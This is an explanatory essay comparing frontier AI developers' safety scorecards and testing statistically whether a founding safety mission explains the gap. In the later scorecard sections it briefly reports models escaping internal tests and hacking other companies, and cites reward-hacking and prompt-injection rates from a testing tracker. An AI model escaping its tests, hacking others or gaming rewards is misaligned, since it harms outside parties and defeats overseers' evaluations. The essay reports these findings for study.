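# What about ten frontier AI developers can show about the effect of a safety mission

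## Which firms are compared, and what would a mission effect be?

Frontier developers are the firms that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. There are about ten, depending on where one draws the line. A few have a safety mission, meaning that their founders named making advanced AI safe as a purpose of the firm from the start. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is the clearest case. OpenAI usually counts too, since it began in 2015 as a non-profit whose stated aim was advanced AI that benefits humanity. Google DeepMind is arguable, because its founders talked about the dangers of advanced AI early on but sold the company to Google in 2014. A safety mission differs from a safety policy, which any firm can adopt later. Meta, for example, has a safety policy but never had a safety mission.

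Funders deciding where to put money, engineers weighing job offers and regulators deciding how far to trust a firm's own controls all have reason to ask whether a safety mission changes what a developer does. A founding statement can't settle the question. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a published scorecard that grades several developers on the same safety criteria, found that leaders' reassuring public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from the firms' commercial conduct and lobbying. Because this makes stated commitments a poor guide to practice, people look at conduct instead. Some point to the scorecards, where Anthropic and OpenAI currently hold the top two places, and others to single episodes at one firm, three of which come up often.

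### The effect and the gap

The mission effect is the difference between how safely a firm with a safety mission behaves and how safely the same firm would have behaved without it. Nobody can observe how the firm would have behaved without its mission, but we can observe the mission gap, which is the average safety score of the firms with a mission minus the average score of the others.

Some notation from Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*, makes the relation between the two exact. Let $X_i$ be 1 if firm $i$ has a safety mission and 0 if it doesn't. Let $Y_i(1)$ be the score the firm would get with a mission and $Y_i(0)$ the score it would get without one. Each firm reveals only one of these, its actual score $Y_i$. With $n_1$ mission firms and $n_0$ others,

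$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_i X_i Y_i - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_i (1-X_i)\,Y_i$$

$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_i X_i\,\bigl(Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\bigr)$$

The effect here is the average over the mission firms, because their conduct is in question. Abadie and colleagues instead average over all units. The gap minus the effect equals the average $Y_i(0)$ of the mission firms minus the average $Y_i(0)$ of the others, which is the difference that would have existed without the mission.

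Suppose, with invented numbers, that mission firms average 2.5 and the others 1.0, a gap of 1.5. If the mission firms would have averaged 2.0 without their missions, the effect is 0.5, and the other 1.0 of the gap would have existed anyway. If they would have averaged 2.7, the gap is the same even though their missions made them slightly less safe.

It is also hard to define "the same firm without its mission". Abadie and colleagues distinguish causes, whose values could have been different, from attributes, which are fixed characteristics of a unit. They treat a state's minimum wage as a cause. A founding mission doesn't fit clearly into either category, because without it Anthropic might not exist, or might employ quite different people. The most workable comparison is probably with an imagined firm that has equally able founders, the same money and the same country, but no safety purpose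 in its charter or recruiting pitch. Some disputes about the mission effect probably arise because people have different alternatives in mind.

The notation also assumes that one firm's mission does not affect its rivals' scores, which may well be false. In 2023 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy (a company protocol for keeping severe risks at an acceptable level). According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the first pilot followed in September 2023, and twelve developers now have such a policy. Anthropic ran that pilot. If the others partly copied it, Anthropic's mission raised its rivals' scores and so shrank the gap, even though it had made the industry safer.

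### Who is on the list

The Summer 2026 edition of the index grades nine firms: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute looked for companies that have deployed the most capable models available, or that did so earlier and still invest heavily in new ones. It judged capability by the 11 April 2026 rankings on Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. It also required at least one firm from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the cut-off, but the institute kept it for one more round because it was still investing in research.

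Other reasonable choices would give different lists. A strict reader could keep only the five American firms that, by the institute's account, have published and updated fuller safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, lists six members on its *Membership* page, including Amazon and Microsoft but not xAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 study from the non-profit SaferAI, covers the twelve developers that had published a framework. The loosest rule in common use counts every company that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit of May 2024. Sixteen did, and four more have joined since, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025).

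Which firms each rule includes matters more than how many. Counting signatures adds organisations such as Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, which are not in the index. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* page lists both as signatories without a framework. Requiring a published framework removes Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai from the nine. None of them has a safety mission, and all four are in the bottom five of the index. Because the index grades firms partly on whether they publish a framework, this rule removes low scorers and so narrows the gap among the nine.

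Choosing firms by capability can bias the comparison. If a safety mission sometimes makes a firm so cautious that it falls behind, that firm drops off the leaderboard. The comparison then includes only the mission firms that kept up, which may be the ones whose missions restrained them least.

### Many variables, small N

A confounder is a feature that goes with having a safety mission and also affects conduct. Four stand out among these firms.

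- Country: the institute thinks the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the firms' own leadership on safety.
- Commercial position: a firm with a leading model and large revenue can afford safety teams and outside testers that a firm struggling to catch up may skip.
- Investors: Google DeepMind and Meta can draw on a parent company's advertising profits, while Anthropic and OpenAI have had to raise outside money from people whose patience with costly precautions may vary.
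- Release of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model): users who download the weights can retrain the safeguards away, and the start-up Gray Swan found open-weight models generally easier to manipulate than closed ones, as iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports.

Mistral, which ranked lowest, objected on roughly this last ground. It told the news agency AFP that the index's framework doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is self-serving, but it has some merit. One indicator is whether a developer prevents fine-tuning (further training by users) from disabling safety mechanisms, and a firm that gives its weights away can do very little about that.

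Worse, the confounders overlap. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai all release open models, are based outside the United States, and lack a safety mission. We would expect low scores from these four firms if missions matter, but also if only open weights or only location matters. The scores can't separate these three explanations, because no Chinese or French firm on the list has a safety mission.

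The political scientist Arend Lijphart (1971) gave this difficulty its standard name in *Comparative Politics and the Comparative Method*, where he wrote that comparisons of a handful of countries have "many variables, small N", with N being the number of cases. An experimenter deals with rival explanations by making two groups alike in everything except the factor under study. A statistician with plenty of data can approximate this by dividing the cases into similar groups and comparing within each one. To see whether education raises political participation, for instance, one compares educated and uneducated people within each age group, since younger people tend to have more schooling. With few cases, the groups soon become too small to compare. If each of the four confounders above is treated as a yes-or-no question, there are $2^4 = 16$ possible kinds of firm. Nine firms leave at least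 seven of these kinds empty, and a controlled comparison needs two firms of the same kind, one with a mission and one without.

Using a regression (an equation that predicts scores from several features at once) doesn't solve this problem. Collier (1993) explains in *The Comparative Method* that statistical comparison rapidly becomes less able to decide between explanations as the number of explanatory factors approaches the number of cases. At the extreme, an equation with a constant and eight features, none of them redundant, fits any nine scores perfectly, so the fit is no evidence for any of the features.

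Lijphart's suggested remedies included adding cases, merging variables that measure nearly the same thing, and concentrating on cases that are alike in most other respects. He noted that looking for similar cases usually leaves fewer of them, which conflicts with the advice to add more. Here too, going from nine developers to sixteen brings in firms that resemble Anthropic less, and keeping only the American developers with closed models leaves perhaps four or five.

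He also warned that with fewer than about ten cases, people give too much weight to a single deviant one and reject a hypothesis because they can quickly think of a contrary example. If the claim is that missions tend to make firms safer, one mission firm behaving badly weakens the claim without refuting it.

### Do ten firms need statistics at all?

A natural objection is that these firms are all, or nearly all, of the frontier developers rather than a sample of them, so there is no larger population to make inferences about and no sampling error. Berk, Western and Weiss (1995) called a dataset that contains all the data that exist an "apparent population".

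The objection is right as far as describing the gap goes. Abadie and colleagues make the same point about the fifty American states. If a researcher has an outcome for every state and asks how the average differs between two groups of them, the answer is known with certainty, and its standard error (the usual measure of uncertainty in an estimate) should be zero. Likewise, the mission gap in the Summer 2026 index is known exactly, given the graders' marks and a decision about which firms have a mission.

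Even if we observed every firm, a claim about what a safety mission causes would still be uncertain. Each of the nine firms has two potential scores, one with a mission and one without, and we can observe only one of them, so nine of the eighteen scores are missing. Abadie and colleagues call the resulting uncertainty design-based. They show that the difference in average scores between treated and untreated units equals the average causal effect in expectation if treatment is assigned at random. Safety missions weren't assigned at random, because people who already worried about AI founded the firms that have them. A statistical test can therefore measure only part of the uncertainty.

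The objection also fails for claims about the next firm. Alexander (2015), in *What's more general than a whole population?*, compares two cases with complete coverage. In a presidential election with full turnout, a margin of error around the winner's share is pointless because the count was meant only to choose a president. A national registry might likewise record the sex of every patient with a certain cancer, but a margin of error can make sense there if the researcher cares about future patients. Asking which developers scored higher this summer is like the election case. Deciding whether to fund a new laboratory because it has a safety charter is like the registry case, since the answer depends on how closely the present ten resemble a firm that will start later and under different laws. Researchers often don't say which wider group they have in mind. Of the thirteen whole-population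 studies in medicine that Alexander found reporting measures of statistical uncertainty, only two named a wider group to which the results might apply.

Some statisticians would reply that all data come from a "super-population" of other times and places they could have come from. Angrist and Pischke mention this view on the website of their textbook Mostly Harmless Econometrics, but say the question has no single answer. The idea seems strained for ten developers, since it is hard to say what the population of possible Anthropics would be. It is cleaner to decide first whether the question is about the gap, the cause or the next firm.

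### The statistical terms

Four invented firms are enough to illustrate the vocabulary. They score 1, 1, 3 and 3. Their average is 2. The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from the average: take each distance, square it, average the squares and take the square root. Here every firm lies 1 away, so the standard deviation is 1. (When the cases are a sample, statisticians divide by one less than their number, which gives about 1.15.)

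Now suppose the two firms that scored 3 have a safety mission, for a gap of 2. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the mission made no difference. If missions were assigned at random, it would be 1 in 6, or about 0.17, because only one of the six ways to pick two firms out of four puts both high scorers in the mission group. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05, so with four firms even a perfect split would not be significant. The p-value is not the probability that missions have no effect, because the calculation assumes they have none.

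A confidence interval gives a range for the effect rather than a yes-or-no answer. The method for calculating a 95% interval captures the true value in 95% of repeated uses, provided its assumptions hold. With few firms, the range is wide. An interval from −0.5 to 2.5 grade points would be compatible with missions that lower a firm's grade slightly and with missions that raise it by more than two letter grades.

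Prior and posterior probabilities describe belief before and after seeing evidence. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that missions make firms safer, then moves to 60% after reading a scorecard, has a prior of 0.5 and a posterior of 0.6. This Bayesian approach doesn't require anyone to imagine drawing the same ten firms again and again. But Alexander points out that it doesn't solve the whole-population problem either, because once the data on every firm are complete, any remaining statement of probability has to be about something wider than those data.

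## How do published scorecards rank the developers, and how stable is the ranking?

To calculate a mission gap we need a safety score for each firm, and several groups publish such scores. Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places on three of the scorecards below, though not always in the same order. The ranking of the other firms depends a good deal on what the graders looked at. A fourth scorecard, which measures transparency, has quite different leaders.

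### The Future of Life index

The Future of Life Institute publishes the broadest scorecard. Its Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains, from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblower protection. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from the firms' own documents, along with benchmark results, news reports and answers to a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the firms in the domains that matched their expertise, and could weight the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores, using the American scale where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and an F is 0.

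| Firm | Score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
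| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The overall grade is the highest letter whose value the score reaches. OpenAI's 2.28 therefore earns a C, since a C+ requires 2.3, although the report's text lists it as a C+. This is the fourth edition of the index, and the Future of Life Institute's homepage still featured it in late 2026.

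The six domains count equally. If we turn the letter grades in the table back into numbers and drop any one domain, the top four firms stay in the same order. The lower half is less stable. Without the current harms domain, xAI would probably rise from seventh to fifth. It got an F in that domain, and reviewers cited reports that its chatbot Grok had mass-produced sexual abuse images of children. Alibaba Cloud got a C-, helped by benchmark results that one reviewer found better than expected.

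Some of the differences in score are also tiny. Suppose five experts graded a domain and one of them raised a firm's grade by a single step, for example from D to D+. That step is worth about 0.33 points, so the firm's overall score would go up by

$$\frac{0.33}{5 \times 6} \approx 0.01$$

which is the whole distance between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The 0.69 points between Google DeepMind and Meta are a different matter. It would help to know how far the experts disagreed with one another, but the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

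### What the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the SaferAI study, scores only what twelve developers commit to in their published safety frameworks. It uses 65 criteria in four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. It adapts the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed serious risks for decades, and gives lower marks to wording like "may consider" than to firm promises.

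Scores on this standard are low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, followed by the Emirati company G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and Nvidia (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). A firm that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have reached only 54%. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the study acknowledges, so G42's third place needs a caveat.

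Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI, 34% to 33%, depends on the governance dimension, where it scored 49% to OpenAI's 35%, partly because no other firm described in detail anything like an executive risk officer. Averaged over the other three dimensions, OpenAI leads by about 33% to 29%. The study assessed a May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised the new version for weakening a commitment to pause development. According to the institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The study's scores therefore describe older documents, and I wouldn't put any weight on which of the two firms comes first.

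### What firms told the White House they would do

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the eight commitments. A company got a point only if it had published enough evidence itself by the end of 2024. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), Anthropic 24, Google 23, Microsoft 22, and Amazon and Meta 20 each. The average score was 53%, and Apple had the lowest at 13%.

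OpenAI leads Anthropic here by a single indicator. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6%. They disagreed on about seven of the 30 indicators per company, and the whole team then settled those by discussion. With that much disagreement, a lead of one indicator is very weak evidence of a difference between the firms.

The top six are the six companies that were members of the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are among the six and have no safety mission, so on this scorecard forum members scored high with or without one. The forum had published technical reports intended partly to help members keep such commitments, but membership may just be a marker of size and of having a policy staff.

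### Transparency has other leaders

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose about what went into building their flagship models, how the models behave and how people use them. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can build on.) The 2025 edition covers thirteen firms (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). They average 40 points out of 100, well below the previous year's average, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). An article of the same title from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

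Firms with a safety mission do not lead Stanford CRFM's transparency index as a group. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four firms that sell mainly to other businesses are the most transparent group. Google and OpenAI both have large consumer products and so fall outside this group, which means at least three of the four have no safety mission. The gap is largest for the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model, where the four averaged about five times as many points as the other nine firms. In the first edition, which compared ten developers including OpenAI and Anthropic, Meta scored highest, with 54 points for its Llama 2 model (Fortune, 2023).

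A high transparency score doesn't show that a firm is safe, because a firm can be open about a careless process. The other scorecards also depend heavily on what firms publish, but different firms lead them, probably because they count different disclosures. The transparency index includes matters such as training data and environmental impact, while the Future of Life index awards points for safety tests, frameworks and whistleblowing policies. A mission firm has an obvious reason to publish its safety policies and test results, but not much reason to publish details of its training data or environmental impact.

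### Where the rankings disagree

Eight firms appear in both the SaferAI study and the scoring by Wang and colleagues. The table compares their results in those two scorecards with the Summer 2026 index, and also includes xAI. A dash means the scorecard doesn't cover the firm.

| Firm | Summer 2026 index (out of 4.3) | Framework commitments | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 80% |
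| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 83% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 77% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 67% |
| Microsoft | – | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | – | 18% | 67% |
| Nvidia | – | 16% | 50% |
| Cohere | – | 8% | 43% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | – |

Eight firms have a score in both of the right-hand columns. Of the 28 pairs they form, three swap places between the columns: Anthropic and OpenAI, Meta and Google, and Meta and Microsoft. No other firm ranks above Anthropic or OpenAI on any scorecard in the table.

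Meta is the hardest firm to place. SaferAI scored it 21%, just ahead of Google DeepMind at 20%. AI Lab Watch, a project in which Zach Stein-Perlman rated developers' work on averting catastrophic risks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports both results and attributes the difference to what each project counted. Meta's framework sets out specific scenarios for how a catastrophe could happen and more detailed plans for monitoring a model after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on optional phrasing. AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life index also give credit for work outside the framework, such as safety research, where Google DeepMind is far ahead.

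I find this explanation only partly convincing. The Future of Life index has a separate domain for safety frameworks, which follows SaferAI's indicators, and its reviewers still graded Google DeepMind (C) above Meta (C-) in that domain. They read newer versions of some documents, which could explain this ranking. It may also be that the difference between 21% and 20% was never meaningful, and that two groups of competent readers can easily disagree about which framework is better.

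Rankings also move between editions. From Winter 2025 to Summer 2026, xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the Future of Life index and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Both firms had a D in the winter, as did Z.ai and DeepSeek, and when four firms are that close, small changes in score produce large changes in rank. The grades, which are more informative, rose from D to D+ for Meta and fell from D to F for xAI.

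Even xAI's fall has several possible causes:

- Its conduct may have got worse, as the reports about Grok's images suggest.
- It didn't answer the institute's survey, for the first time since the index began, so the reviewers had less evidence in its favour.
- The institute added two indicators to the current harms domain, one on major safety incidents and one on military use. xAI got an F in that domain, and the institute notes that the firm is committed to military deployment "without ideological constraints".
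- The panel gained a new member.

We can't separate these four factors using the published grades. Reading the drop as a measure of how much xAI's conduct changed in six months assumes that the other three didn't matter.

### Scores for what firms disclose

Five of the nine firms answered the 2026 survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. They are also the top five in the ranking, with an average score of 1.83, compared with 0.58 for the four that didn't answer.

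Part of this difference comes from how the index works. Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and a firm that doesn't answer also loses the chance to describe unpublished practices. But firms with good practices have more reason to answer, so we can't treat the whole 1.25 points as a penalty for not answering. The Future of Life Institute designed the survey to fill gaps in what firms publish, for example about whistleblower protection and outside evaluations of their models, but it acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice. It also has to assume that what firms say about themselves is true.

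Developers' willingness to answer depends on who is asking. Anthropic replied to the Future of Life survey. For the 2025 transparency index, Google, OpenAI and Meta submitted reports on their own models, but the index team had to prepare Anthropic's, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*.

Some important precautions, such as protecting model weights from theft, leave almost no public trace. Wang and colleagues gave eleven of the sixteen companies no points for this, but they acknowledge that a company may keep such measures quiet because publishing them would help an attacker. The Future of Life index leaves out spending on this kind of security because firms rarely disclose it.

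The opposite error is also possible, because firms can publish good commitments and then break them. xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, yet the company released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers normally report them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* mentions this case among its limitations, since it scored every framework at face value. It also didn't judge whether the promised processes were any good, so a firm could score well for setting a danger threshold that was too high to catch anything.

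A company can also earn credit in an area where it has a serious failing. Wang and colleagues gave Meta its point for protecting children because it works with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, even though encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Several companies got full marks for watermarking because they make no audio or images to watermark. The same rules applied to every company, but a total of 20 points can still reflect quite different conduct.

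The current harms domain of the Future of Life index, which combines benchmark results with a record of real incidents, depends least on firms' documents. Anthropic still leads it, with a B-. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud (both C-) score higher than Meta (D-), although Meta is well ahead of them overall. I take this as a sign that the lower half of the overall ranking depends heavily on firms' documents. The domain also has limits, since benchmarks miss most real-world harm and firms with many users are more likely to be sued.

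Scores also go out of date quickly. In July 2026, weeks after the index stopped collecting evidence, it emerged that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped internal tests and hacked other companies (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #78*).

### Why agreement is weak confirmation

Three scorecards put Anthropic and OpenAI on top. Their agreement is not strong evidence that the ranking is right, because the graders did not work separately from different evidence.

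Some of the scorecards draw directly on others. The Future of Life Institute took the indicators for its safety frameworks domain from SaferAI, which also supplied the evidence behind SaferAI's own assessment, although the institute's reviewers did the scoring. For safety research, the institute used AI Lab Watch's record of what each firm had published and added newer work. Wang and colleagues modelled their method on the 2023 transparency index, and two of them, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the 2025 edition.

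This direct borrowing probably doesn't explain much of the ranking. Safety frameworks make up one sixth of the Future of Life score, and removing them doesn't change the order of the top four. Safety research is one of four indicators in another domain. The White House scoring and the transparency index share a method and authors but have different firms at the top.

The shared source material is a bigger worry. Suppose a developer writes exceptionally clear policy documents but is otherwise no more careful than its rivals. SaferAI would overrate the developer because it scores only those documents. Wang and colleagues would too, because they accept only what a company publishes about itself, and so would most of the Future of Life domains. All three would agree and be wrong for the same reason. Adding a fourth scorecard of this kind would make us more confident in the ranking without making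 it more accurate.

The criteria may also share a bias. Graders now treat a good frontier safety policy as a central part of safety, and Anthropic was the first to pilot one. If Anthropic's early version shaped their idea of what a good policy contains, its high marks partly reflect being first. SaferAI's use of standards from aviation and nuclear power reduces this risk somewhat, but its researchers still had to decide how those standards apply to AI.

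Testing the models directly would confirm the ranking better than relying on the firms' documents. Gray Swan does this in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 criteria, including reward hacking, where a model finds a way to get a high score without doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives reward-hacking rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for two of Anthropic's Claude models, against 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates fit the order on the scorecards for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but not for Google.

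Google does far better on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in the material a model reads. Attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against its Gemini 4 Argon, among the lowest rates in the comparison. Since Argon and Flash are different models, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the test and how much to the model. Someone could make Google look like the safest or the most dangerous of these developers by choosing which row of the tracker to cite.

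Gray Swan isn't fully independent of the firms it tests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all use its security services, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. Its customers finished at both ends of the reward-hacking table, so being a customer doesn't guarantee a good result. Still, OpenAI got the tracker's best score on that test, and it would be good for another group to repeat it.

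## What can a statistical test on about ten firms show?

Here I take the nine overall scores in the Summer 2026 index at face value, despite doubts about how much they reflect disclosure. I examine whether the mission gap could be a coincidence, and how much the answer depends on which firms we compare and how we label them. The calculations are my own and use only the nine published scores, so anyone with a spreadsheet can check them.

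A test is needed even though Anthropic and OpenAI hold the top two places. Two of the nine firms have to come top, and sometimes they will share a feature that did not put them there. In *Quality Meets Quantity*, the political scientist Sekhon points out that one can learn about causes from very few cases without considering chance, but only if the outcome has a single possible cause, the cause always produces it, and there is no measurement error. Safety grades meet none of these conditions.

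### The gap and its interval

If Anthropic and OpenAI count as mission firms and the other seven do not, the mission firms average 2.47 grade points and the others 0.93, a gap of 1.54 points, or about one and a half letter grades.

The usual 95% interval for a difference between two averages is

$$\text{gap} \pm t \times s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}}$$

Here $s$ is the typical distance of a score from its own group's average, pooled over both groups, and equals 0.54. With $n_1 = 2$ and $n_0 = 7$, the square root is 0.80, so the standard error is 0.43. The multiplier $t$ depends on the degrees of freedom, which are the number of scores minus the number of estimated averages. With $9 - 2 = 7$ degrees of freedom, $t$ is 2.36. The margin is therefore 1.03, and the interval runs from about 0.5 to 2.6.

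This calculation assumes that scores in the two groups follow bell curves with the same spread. We can't check that for the mission firms because we have only two scores, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, which are 0.38 apart. Nearly all of the estimate of spread comes from the other seven firms.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test doesn't assume that the data follow a bell curve. The idea goes back to an experiment that the statistician Ronald Fisher described in 1935. A colleague claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first, so Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, and served them in random order. There are 70 ways to divide eight cups into two groups of four, so someone who can't taste the difference has a 1 in 70 chance of sorting them all correctly (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024, *Randomization Inference*).

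The next best result, getting three of the four milk-first cups right, is much weaker evidence of skill. Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea and differences between permutation tests*, calculate that a person who is only guessing does at least this well 17 times in 70, or 24% of the time. No p-value between 1.4% and 24% is possible, because an experiment this small can produce only a few different p-values.

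For the nine firms, the test goes like this:

1. Calculate the observed gap, 1.54.
2. Assume for the sake of argument that a mission makes no difference to any firm's score. Then each firm would have got the same score whichever firms had the missions.
3. List every way of giving two mission labels to nine firms. There are $9 \times 8 / 2 = 36$.
4. Calculate the gap for each of the 36.
5. Count how many are at least as large as the observed one, and divide by 36.

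In the notation of Ritzwoller and colleagues, with $M$ ways of shuffling the data $X$ and a test statistic $T$ (here, the gap), the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{g} I\{T(gX) \ge T(X)\}$$

where $gX$ is the data after shuffle $g$, and $I$ is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The sum includes the actual labelling, so $\hat p$ can never be zero.

Only the real labelling, out of the 36, reaches 1.54, so the p-value is 1/36, or 0.028, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold. The second-highest value is 1.36, for Anthropic with Google DeepMind, and the lowest is −1.12, for DeepSeek with Mistral.

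This is a one-sided p-value, because it counts only gaps in favour of mission firms. If we also count equally large gaps in the other direction, it stays at 1/36, since even the bottom pair doesn't reach −1.54. Some researchers double the one-sided value, which would give 0.056. I don't think we should give much weight to the label "significant" when it depends on such a routine choice.

The result also depends on OpenAI (2.28) scoring higher than Google DeepMind (2.01). If Google DeepMind had finished above OpenAI and the other firms had kept their places, the p-value would have been at least 2/36, or 0.056. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI had both scored a perfect 4.3, the p-value would still have been 1/36, because that is the lowest value possible with 36 labellings.

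The shuffle can also give an interval for the effect of a mission, if we assume that a mission adds the same amount to any firm's score. We subtract a trial amount from Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores and repeat the test. If the amount is below 0.27, the two firms remain the top pair, and the test rejects the amount as too small. If it is above 2.33, they become the bottom pair, and the test rejects it as too large. The interval is therefore 0.27 to 2.33, with a confidence level of $1 - 2/36$, or 94.4%. There are too few labellings for this method to give a bounded interval at a full 95%.

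### What the shuffle assumes

Fisher could rely on his 1 in 70 because he had put the cups in random order himself, but nobody assigned safety missions to firms at random. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, call a shuffle with no physical randomisation behind it a "quasi-randomization test". The arithmetic may be the same, but the conclusion also requires assuming that the units are interchangeable apart from their labels. Firms that look comparable in every way we can think of may still differ in ways we overlooked.

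A hospital trial in Melbourne illustrates how much this can matter. Six wards lost weekend physiotherapy and similar services, one ward each month, in random order. Zhang and Zhao tested whether this changed how long patients stayed. Shuffling the order of the wards, which the trial had randomized, gave a p-value of 0.083 for the simple difference in average stay. Shuffling which ward each patient had visited gave a p-value that rounded to zero, but the wards had different specialties, so patients were not interchangeable between them. The second method also gave unstable answers. Its interval for the effect, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.30 to 0.42 without any adjustment and 0.04 to 0.19 after adjusting for ward.

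Random sampling can also justify a shuffle. Hemerik and Goeman distinguish tests based on random assignment from tests based on random sampling, such as comparing the heights of a hundred Englishmen and a hundred Frenchmen drawn at random from their populations. Random sampling can't justify the test here, because the nine developers aren't a sample.

According to *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (2013), the test's error rate is guaranteed when both groups come from the same distribution, but equal averages alone are not enough. If missions left the average score unchanged but made firms' scores more variable, the test could reject the hypothesis of equal averages too often or too rarely. With only two mission firms, we would be unlikely to detect that difference in variability.

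Random assignment wouldn't have made the two groups alike either, because, as Sekhon notes, it balances groups on other characteristics only if the sample is large. If a lottery had given missions to two of these nine firms, both would have been American-owned in 10 of the 36 possible draws, or 28%. The test would still have been valid, because with a lottery the p-value accounts for such accidents of the draw. Without a lottery, it doesn't account for why the founders who wrote safety missions were American.

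I'd therefore conclude from the 1/36 only that chance would rarely put the two mission labels on the two top scorers. Our explanation for the match could still be wrong.

### Holding country roughly constant

The most obvious rival explanation is country. Both mission firms are American, while four of the other seven are Chinese or French. We can hold country roughly constant by keeping only the five firms with American owners, which are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. (Google DeepMind is based in London, so a stricter reader might leave it out.)

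Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI average 1.33, so the gap falls by about a quarter, from 1.54 to 1.14. That is roughly what we'd expect if country explained part of the difference. The remaining gap is still more than a full letter grade.

The uncertainty grows much more than the gap shrinks. The 95% interval now runs from about −0.5 to 2.8. Estimating two averages from five scores leaves three degrees of freedom, which raises the multiplier $t$ from 2.36 to 3.18. The standard error also rises, from 0.43 to 0.53.

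The permutation test is affected even more, because there are only ten ways to choose which two of the five firms get the mission label. Anthropic and OpenAI are again the top pair, so the p-value is 1/10, the smallest value the test can give for any set of scores. The result therefore can't be significant at the 0.05 level, however much safer the mission firms are.

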